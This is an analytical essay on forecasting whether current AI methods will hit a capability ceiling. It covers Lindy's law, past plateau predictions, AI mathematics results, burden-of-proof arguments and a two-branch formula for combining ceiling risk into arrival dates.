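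Some forecasters name the possibilities without choosing between them. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* describes one future in which language models keep improving at their recent pace and another in which they level off after a year or two, perhaps because transformers, like the older support vector machine, have a hard limit. This is a fair description of an open question, but readers can't use it as a forecast without knowing how likely each future is.

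*A Bear Case*, a forum post with predictions about AI progress, takes a firmer position. It says that scaling chains of thought to millions of tokens "may or may not lead to math being solved", but adds, "I expect it won't." It also predicts that RL on LLMs won't generalise meaningfully beyond areas where answers are easy to check. Neither prediction has a number attached, but both show which way the author leans, so later results can count for or against them. That would not be possible if the post had only declined to rule out either outcome. Mathematics is not solved, but the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reports makes the first prediction look too pessimistic. The second has done better so far, since METR's November 2026 update found that models were still weak at work that needs judgement.

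## What to expect by default and who must argue the case

If researchers were unlikely to have found a ceiling by now even if one existed, their failure to find one changes a forecast only slightly, so the forecast depends largely on the starting expectation. Some people base that expectation on how long the trend has already lasted, and others on how often earlier announcements of its end were premature. Many sceptics presume that general intelligence is far off until someone gives a good reason to think otherwise.

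### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In his example, a visitor who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but if the last one was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Alexander dates the "scaling era" of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. By Lindy's law, it should continue for another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

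The reasoning goes back to *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott assumes that you come across a process at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted for a time $t_p$ and has $t_f$ still to go, the share of its life already over is $t_p/(t_p+t_f)$, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process has more than y years left exactly when that share is below $t_p/(t_p+y)$, so

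$$P(t_f>y)=\frac{t_p}{t_p+y}$$

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, so the chance that it ends within that time is 22%, which is Alexander's figure. Its chance of lasting seven more years is one half.

The same argument gives a 95% range for the time left, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. Gott used it to estimate that our species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total. For the trend in AI, the range is about two more months to 273 more years.

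The 22% also depends on reading Lindy's law as a claim about the median time left. Alexander also words it as a claim about the average, which gives a different answer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that if the average time left is always $a$ times the present age, the chance of reaching age $L$ must be proportional to $L^{-(1+a)/a}$. With $a = 1$, the chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts two more years is (7/9)², or 60%, so the risk that it ends is 40%. In the median version, the average time left is infinite, because a few processes last enormously long.

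The physicist Carlton Caves rejects the argument itself in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He argues that arriving at a random moment doesn't let you predict how much longer a process will last from its present age. Before you know the age, you have a 78% chance of arriving in the first 7/9 of the process's life. Once you know that it is seven years old, you also have to consider how common different lifetimes are. If processes of this kind never last more than eight years, this one has at most a year left, even if you arrived at a random moment.

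Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, supplies the missing assumption about lifetimes, a "vague" prior that gives a total lifetime of T a weight proportional to 1/T. A random visitor's chance of finding the process at exactly its present age is also proportional to 1/T, so multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/T². Summing the probability of every lifetime beyond $t_p+y$ then produces the original formula. By the same reasoning, a traveller in an unknown town who sees a tram numbered 100 should think there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 trams.

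Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows that Gott's rule amounts to assuming a death rate of 1/T at age T. That assumption could suit something with no natural lifespan, but it fails badly for people. Gott was 46 when his 1993 paper came out, and the rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

Gott replies with tests on mixed groups. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day the 1993 paper appeared, 40 had since closed, all within the 95% range. The range also held for 295 of 312 world leaders, close to the predicted 95%. But Gott accepts that one shouldn't apply the rule to only the youngest or oldest members of a group, or to a marriage while attending the wedding, because the guests have come to see it begin.

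Forecasters didn't come across the trend in AI at random either. People began asking when it would end because it had become spectacular, and nobody knows whether that tends to happen early or late in a trend's life. The forecaster also has to choose which trend to time:

| Trend | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
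| Transformers | 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The scaling era | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in METR's time horizons | 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

These figures can all be right because they describe different events. Transformers could stall while deep learning kept advancing with another kind of network. But Alexander also says that a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape. METR's time horizons began growing faster in 2024, so by that rule the figure for time horizons is 50%. The next change of shape could be another acceleration, so neither 22% nor 50% is the probability of a stall.

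Another problem is that Lindy's law gives different forecasts depending on whether it is applied to years or to a resource such as computing power, which is what a ceiling concerns. Suppose the total computing power that developers have used for training quadruples every year. Applied to computing power, Lindy's law gives a 50% chance that progress stops before the total doubles, which takes six months. Applied to years, it gives a 50% chance that progress stops within seven years. The law gives no reason to prefer either unit.

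Alexander offers Lindy's law only to people who don't trust detailed models of AI progress. According to Alexander, forecasters who study data centres and research expect scaling to continue at the current rate for a few more years. Anyone who knows of a limit of that kind should use it, as Caves recommends for human lifespans. Lindy's law is more useful as a check on people who claim to know nothing about the process yet feel sure it is about to end, since even the highest figure in the table is only 50%.

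### Premature plateaus and real ones

The Wharton curve fit tops Alexander's list of premature forecasts of a plateau, which also includes two cases from outside AI. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling in country after country. Solar power kept growing despite repeated forecasts in the International Energy Agency's yearly outlook that its growth would stop.

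Other plateaus were real. The airspeed record has stood since the 1970s. Processor clock speeds, which set how many basic steps a chip takes per second, rose for about 33 years after the first microprocessor, then almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot and cost too much. Lindy's law would have put the chance of the trend ending within two years at about 6%. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute the rule, but an engineer who had measured the heat could have made a much better forecast. That forecast would have applied only to clock speeds, since computers kept getting faster as manufacturers put several processors on each chip.

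Alexander chose these examples because they had failed, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them. Repeated predictions, such as the yearly solar forecasts, also inflate the count of failures. If a trend lasts ten years and someone predicts every January that it will end that year, nine of the ten predictions are wrong even though the trend does end.

People remember failed predictions of success too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that the technology would do better than radiologists within five years. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) opens with that prediction and points out that, six years later, AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

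### The wall of 2022

The Nautilus essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known announcement of a plateau in AI. Marcus wrote that the scaling of deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to some cranberry juice, it continued, "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on explicit rules outscored the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus concluded that AI would very likely need to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, as in algebra or ordinary programs.

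Anyone who took the title at face value and expected little further progress was badly wrong. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good so quickly.

Marcus's narrower point about scaling has held up better. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-3 but had no training in long reasoning, and it scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. So larger versions of GPT-3 might not have learned to reason well. Many of the strongest systems now also run programs and proof checkers, which manipulate symbols, so Marcus could count them as partial hybrids.

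The essay is hard to score because its main claims contain "may" and "perhaps". In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described it as an essay about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. Developers always change other things while they scale, so even the arrival of AGI might not refute that claim. It is also of limited use for forecasting what AI companies will achieve by whatever means they choose.

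*A Bear Case* predicted in early 2025 that LLMs wouldn't solve mathematics, which is easier to check. It added that if they did, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions", so their success would count against its whole outlook.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

In November 2025 the forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why LLMs had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite writing trillions of tokens. Its author doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would change this. Within a year, models had produced many new ideas in mathematics.

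In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems for a project called First Proof. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson) reports that, between them, four systems got passing grades on seven of the ten. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. Mathematicians had never before excluded a strip of constant width. The Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, was resolved in November.

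djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been open six months earlier and were now resolved. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

An older base rate makes the change look just as large. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, so a list of 100 would lose about 0.35 in six months. The sample is biased, since it contains the conjectures that people remembered well enough to put on Wikipedia, but no plausible correction would turn 0.35 into 32. (The conjectures also broke Lindy's law. Their survival followed an exponential curve, which means that an old conjecture was as likely to fall in a given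 year as a young one.)

Such models can produce new mathematics, if that means true theorems that nobody had proved before. They did not do so mainly by finding counterexamples to other people's conjectures, which account for only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%). Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

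A sceptic can still say that the models recombine existing ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". But Sauer calls those solutions deeply creative, and remarks that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), knows of no direct practical use for the results, but sees clever new ideas in all 372 papers and expects that people who understood them could do new things with them. This leaves the sceptic with the claim that models can't build a new field from new concepts. Solving existing problems doesn't settle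 that claim, but Byrnes's linear algebra test addresses it.

Selection is an obvious worry when a company publishes its own model's successes. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. The difference matters a lot to a mathematician who wants an answer to one particular problem, but it doesn't affect whether models can ever do something, since a single success is enough to show that they can. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to affect the conclusion.

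The other tests leave less room for selection. First Proof's organisers fixed the problems before the systems attempted them, and djbinder's ranking depends on what mathematicians had written about. METR suggests a similar, admittedly crude, approach of measuring how quickly people and machines solve problems from existing lists such as David Hilbert's. The 3,600 or so problems that OpenAI's model didn't solve are weak evidence of a limit, because its successes averaged about three hours of computing each and a longer effort might have solved more.

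It is harder to tell whether an old method or a new one produced the results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. If the training included something new, the results refute a ceiling on AI systems in general but provide little evidence about the methods that Marcus criticised in 2022.

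### The sceptics' default

Many sceptics accept that models have improved but think that people who extrapolate to general intelligence are the ones who must argue their case. These sceptics point out that no scaling law predicts which abilities the next tenfold increase in scale will bring. Companies have already used most of the easily available good text. A trend can also stop abruptly with no sign in the earlier data, as the growth in clock speeds did.

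These are good reasons to distrust a straight line drawn all the way to AGI. They are much weaker reasons to expect a stall soon, because sceptics can't tell from the trend line when it will end either. AI's mathematical ability in 2026 is a good example of an ability that was hard to predict, and this time the unexpected result was evidence against the sceptics' view.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Part of its case is that AI learns slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league at the video game StarCraft II. Even on very generous assumptions, a human professional has had about 23 years of practice, so the program learned more than 2,500 times more slowly. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning for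 LLMs by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.

Both points count against reaching AGI by scaling today's recipes, but they can't support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000 unless the author is almost certain that the argument is sound. If there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, then the overall chance of AGI by 2032 is at least 0.5%, five times the author's upper limit.

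The forecast should also have risen since it was made. Suppose the mathematical results of 2026 had a 1% chance under the author's view of LLMs and a 20% chance under a more optimistic view. Seeing the results multiplies the odds in favour of the optimistic view by 20. If the author thought AGI by 2032 was likely only under the optimistic view, their probability for it would rise from 0.1% to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and 2% is still low, but a forecaster who stays at 0.1% has to explain why the failed prediction about novel ideas wasn't important to their case.

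The post makes a better point about people who assume that researchers will eventually overcome every obstacle. The author argues that recent progress shouldn't have led these people to bring their forecasts forward, since a curve fitted to past progress can't show when someone will have the new ideas they are relying on. That seems too strong, because recent progress included changes of method as well as scale, and more money and researchers are now going into the search for the next method.

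### Who has to prove what

Alexander and the sceptics each say that the other side has to argue its case, and each is right for some uses of forecasts.

Whoever makes a claim has to support it. If someone says that AGI will arrive by 2030 and offers only a trend line, a sceptic can reasonably reply that they haven't made the case, and doesn't need a theory of intelligence to do so. But a sceptic who says that AI will never reach some level is also making a claim, and has to support it. Alexander asks such sceptics for a model that includes data-centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress. If they treat AI as a black box instead, he asks why they don't expect what Lindy's law predicts.

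Setting a probability is different, because neither side wins by default. The chances that AI will and won't reach a level add up to 100%, so a low figure for one is a high figure for the other, and both need reasons. A criminal court has to reach a verdict, and it can acquit someone the jurors think is probably guilty because it would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A forecaster doesn't have to give a verdict and can say 60%. Alexander is right in this setting. People who say they don't understand AI progress still need a starting probability, and "nobody has proved it" doesn't justify one close to zero. Lindy's law gives a rough number, but critics can see how it was reached and argue with it.

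When people choose precautions, the burden depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of D if AI passes some level, which happens with probability p. On average it saves pD, so it is worth taking when

$$p>\frac{C}{D}$$

A plan that costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if AI reaches the level is worth having when p, the probability of reaching it, is above 2%. Its supporters don't have to show that AI will probably reach the level, but an opponent would have to show that the chance is very small. If a $1 million share in a data centre returns $1.25 million when AI reaches the level and nothing otherwise, it breaks even only at 80%, so the person seeking the investment has to make a strong case that AI will get there. With p at 30%, it makes sense to pay for the plan and turn down the data centre.

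People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on both decisions. If the level is AGI by 2030, Demski's 60% is high enough to justify the plan but too low to justify the data centre. Someone at 3%, which is within the range Tsvi gives, should make the same two choices. They would disagree about a precaution that is worthwhile only above 20%, so better evidence about ceilings would be worth seeking for that decision.

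## Putting an unknown ceiling into a forecast

A forecaster who can't tell whether a ceiling exists can still estimate when AI will reach some level, by splitting the forecast in two. Either the current method can reach the level, or it stalls first and someone has to find a successor and scale it up. Let c be the probability that the method has a ceiling below the level. Let a be the chance that AI reaches the level by a given year if there is no such ceiling, and b the chance if there is. Then

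$$P(\text{arrival by the year})=(1-c)\,a+c\,b$$

Suppose, using invented numbers for the year 2035, that c is 40%, a is 60% and b is 25%. The total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 46%. Here a is below 100% because a method with no ceiling may still be too slow or too expensive to get there by 2035, and b is above zero because a successor might get there if the method has a ceiling.

If the forecaster doubles the chance of a ceiling to 80%, the total falls only to 32%. Raising c by ten points lowers the total by 3.5 points, a tenth of the gap between a and b. Two people who put the chance of a ceiling at 40% and 80% therefore end up 14 points apart, and they could easily disagree by more than that about a or b.

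To get a date instead of a probability, the forecaster can repeat the calculation for several years. These numbers are also invented:

| Year | Arrival if no ceiling (a) | Arrival if ceiling (b) | Total if c = 40% | Total if c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 5% | 23% | 11% |
| 2035 | 60% | 25% | 46% | 32% |
| 2040 | 75% | 45% | 63% | 51% |
| 2050 | 88% | 70% | 81% | 74% |

The median date, when the total passes 50%, moves from about 2036 to about 2040. The ceiling matters most for near dates. Doubling c halves the chance of arrival by 2030, because there is little time to find and scale a successor, but it takes only seven percentage points off the chance of arrival by 2050.

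The effect is also larger for someone who doesn't expect a successor. If b for 2035 is 2% instead of 25%, doubling c cuts the total from 37% to 14%.

### When the branches are connected

The formula is correct even if the two branches are connected, but a forecaster who changes c may have to change b as well. Suppose new evidence raises c to 80% because models seem to lack useful feedback on open-ended research, the kind of limit Zhao describes. A successor method would need that feedback too. If b drops to 10%, the total is 20%, instead of the 32% it would be with b unchanged. But companies might also respond to an obvious plateau by moving their money into alternatives. If that raises b to 40%, the total is 44%, almost the same as before the bad news.

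The height of the ceiling also matters. If LLMs stall only after they are good enough to do AI research, they can help look for their successor. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate software work and then research, Daniel Kokotajlo expects new paradigms soon after automation speeds up research.

That may be close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The paper forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

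A forecaster who finds this convincing should use a higher b for ceilings above that level than for ceilings below it. But if Byrnes is right that LLMs can't build new concepts on top of one another, and the successor requires such concepts, a large number of automated LLM researchers might speed up everything except the search for the successor.

### How soon could a successor arrive?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander argues that AGI need not be far away even if LLMs stall, though people who expect a stall often conclude that it is. The missing idea may not be very far from LLMs. The brain is a neural network, so Alexander expects AGI to be one too, and probably to use deep learning. Even LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from LLMs. On that view, the missing advance is about as large as the transformer.

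The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. By Lindy's law, the chance that the next advance of that size comes within y years is y/(9 + y), or 25% for three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, so an advance as large as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take about the same time, three to five years.

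Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how uncertain such an estimate is. It has nothing between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who used the same rule in 1976 would have given a 25% chance of the next landmark within three years, but it took 34. That doesn't refute the rule, which gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, but it is a reason not to rely on the next advance arriving by the forecast date.

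The 25% is also only the chance of an invention. To get b, a forecaster needs to know how long the new method would take to scale and how likely it is to be enough to reach the level. If scaling takes two years, the invention has to come within seven years for the level to be reached by 2035, nine years from now. The probability of that is 7/16, or 44%. If there is a 60% chance that an advance of this size is enough, b is about 26%, close to the figure in the example. If scaling takes five years, as it did from the transformer to ChatGPT, b falls to 18%.

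Alexander answers the objection that ideas get harder to find by arguing that fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about the same. AI has been gaining researchers unusually fast. But the AI Futures Project's earlier model left out diminishing returns to software research. Adding them, along with lower estimates of how much AI was already helping researchers, delayed the forecast by about two years. The correction for diminishing returns concerns steady gains in efficiency, and nobody knows whether rare breakthroughs follow the same pattern.

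Alexander's reply also fits poorly with another claim in the same post, that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If so, most of the new researchers are working on LLMs, and their number is a poor measure of how hard anyone is looking for a replacement.

Another objection is that a new method may not start where the old one stopped. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then a return to the old pace. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist.

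Whether Alexander is right about this probably depends on how much of an LLM the successor can reuse. Developers added reasoning training to base models they already had, so the new technique started with everything those models had learned. A model trained without text pretraining can use the same chips, but it has to learn everything again, perhaps from data nobody has collected. Forecasters could reasonably assume a delay of a year or less if the successor builds on LLMs and several years if it replaces them.

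### Who is betting on alternatives

Several well-known researchers left large AI companies to work on replacements. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, three of their startups have each raised about $1 billion or more.

Two of them, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and LeCun's AMI Labs, work on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and, in more ambitious versions, what an action will do. LeCun's design compresses what it observes into an abstract description, leaving out unimportant details, and predicts in those terms instead of predicting every word or pixel. LeCun hopes such a system could plan long tasks, which LLMs still do unreliably, by simulating the results of its actions.

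David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build a system that learns from its own experience without imitating people, as his AlphaZero mastered chess without studying human games. Unreasonable Labs has raised $13.5 million. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares an LLM to a very dense net that always has some small holes, and wants to combine LLMs with a structured map of concepts that can change after training.

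So far there is little evidence that any of these approaches will overtake LLMs. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which supports the view that a replacement would start well behind. These models need a lot of first-person video to improve, and startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Unreasonable Labs presented a 3D-printed lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing as an early success, but Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar result.

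It is unclear whether LLMs lack world models. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside the model. Others trained transformers to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but found that the map implied by the models was full of impossible streets.

The investments are a reason to raise b, because a successor is more likely to be ready if people are already working on it. They don't show that LLMs have a ceiling. The large companies are also looking for a successor. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, which suggests that Alexander was too quick to assume they would wait for a plateau. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50%, which is one of the few public estimates that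 can stand in for c.

### A fixed method in a changing field

A forecaster also has to decide how broadly to define the current method. A single recipe very likely has a ceiling, but that ceiling hardly matters because developers will have changed the recipe within months. If the method includes anything AI companies might do, b has no role, because every successor is already part of the method.

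The distinction matters because much recent progress came from better methods. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, reaching a given capability would take 1/216 as much compute after three years.

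Forecasters often combine the two kinds of progress into "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In a model published by Open Philanthropy, for example, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. This measure treats every improvement in algorithms as if it were more computing power, but more computing power doesn't help a method that has reached its ceiling.

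In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, some changes to a recipe raised its asymptote, and others mainly helped it approach its asymptote sooner. A single yearly rate of progress doesn't separate the two kinds of change, so a forecaster who extends it knows how fast the field has been moving but not how much of that progress could take the field past a ceiling.

Kaplan's account is still evidence against treating the method as fixed. If algorithms have contributed more than compute, a forecast based on scaling one method leaves out the source of most past progress. But the two contributions are hard to separate, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a chip shortage would slow both the scaling of LLMs and the search for a successor.

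### Costs and shortages

The large amount of computation that progress can require belongs in a different part of the formula from a ceiling. For example, Toby Ord estimated in October 2025, from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, that raising a typical reasoning score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation when the model answers, or 10,000 times as much during reinforcement learning.

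Companies could afford the early increases because they had started with so little RL. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive, and beyond that the total cost grows almost as fast as the amount of RL. Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. The remaining way to use more compute was to let models think for longer, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

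Ord's argument is about cost, so it is a reason to lower a but not to change c. Counting the same cost in both places makes the forecast too pessimistic. Suppose Ord's argument lowers a from 60% to 45% in the example, which brings the total to 37%. If the forecaster also raises c from 40% to 60% because "RL is hitting a wall", the total drops further, to 33%, because the same cost has been counted twice.

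Ord's estimate also assumes that the algorithms stay the same, but a more efficient RL method would need less compute for the same gain. The estimate relies on a few charts from one company. AI kept advancing quickly through 2026, especially in mathematics, so the amount of compute RL needed didn't stop the field. Ord may still have been right about how much it needed in 2025.

A panel of experts writes the AI100 report for Stanford University every five years. In the November 2026 edition, the panel attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, and adds that the approach is "running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and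 that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The same report calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues. The shortages could justify lowering a for pure scaling, but not forecasting that AI will stall.

Shortages are easier to forecast than ceilings because people can count power stations and chip factories. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power, chips, data and communication delays would still allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. The estimate is of available computation, so it is compatible with any view about how capable the resulting models would be. It also concerns what is physically possible, so it doesn't contradict the AI100 panel's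 point about cost.

### What published forecasts do about ceilings

Few published forecasts include an explicit probability that the current method will stall. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors came close. It estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and gave some probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050.

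Open Philanthropy's later model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling approaches within the current paradigm, so its output is an estimate of a in the two-branch calculation. With its original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that updating it for faster growth in compute and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a ceiling should expect a later median than these models give.

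The AI Futures Project's model extends METR's trend in time horizons, then adjusts it down for slower growth in compute and investment and up for AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters account for the possibility that LLMs lack something essential mostly through their own judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Lifland's 90th-percentile date moved much further, from 2062 to 2085. A ceiling would have the same effect if a successor method were slow to arrive, leaving the early dates fairly similar and making the late ones much later.

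By August 2026 the group had two more ways to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated trends in how much AI speeds up programmers and in AI companies' revenue, as well as in time horizons. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

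The agreement between the three methods is reassuring about a but gives almost no evidence about c, because all three extend a recent trend and would be wrong if a ceiling stopped models from improving. The forecasters also chose many of the settings by judgement, and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Brendan Halstead's adjustment in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is easier to interpret. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. If the whole cut came from a possible ceiling, rearranging the formula gives

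$$c=\frac{a-P}{a-b}$$

With the table's illustrative values of b, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2035, both cuts imply a c of 10/65, or about 15%. Halstead never gave such a figure and had other unknowns in mind, so 15% is more of an upper limit on the probability this adjustment gives to a ceiling. A reader who thinks a ceiling is much more likely than that would need to make a bigger cut.

These forecasts also move by years for reasons unrelated to ceilings. Between April and December 2025, structural changes to the AI Futures Project's model delayed its date for full coding automation by three to five years, about as much as doubling c did in the table. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because models were improving faster than expected. The forecast for 2027 followed in November.

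Surveys of experts usually ask for a date, which combines a, b and c, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for full automation of every occupation was 2116. The answers also depended on whether researchers had to give a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. Differences this large suggest that many of the researchers had no settled forecast.

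A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a question much closer to c. About 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, so the result doesn't show that experts think AGI is far off, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who expects a successor to current approaches in 2030 could have given the same answer.

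The 76% isn't a probability of a ceiling either. If those respondents gave scaling a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%, making c 68%. With the a and b from the first example, the chance of arrival by 2035 would still be 36%. Using 76% as c would give 33%, so this mistake changes the forecast less than a modest disagreement about how soon a successor could arrive.
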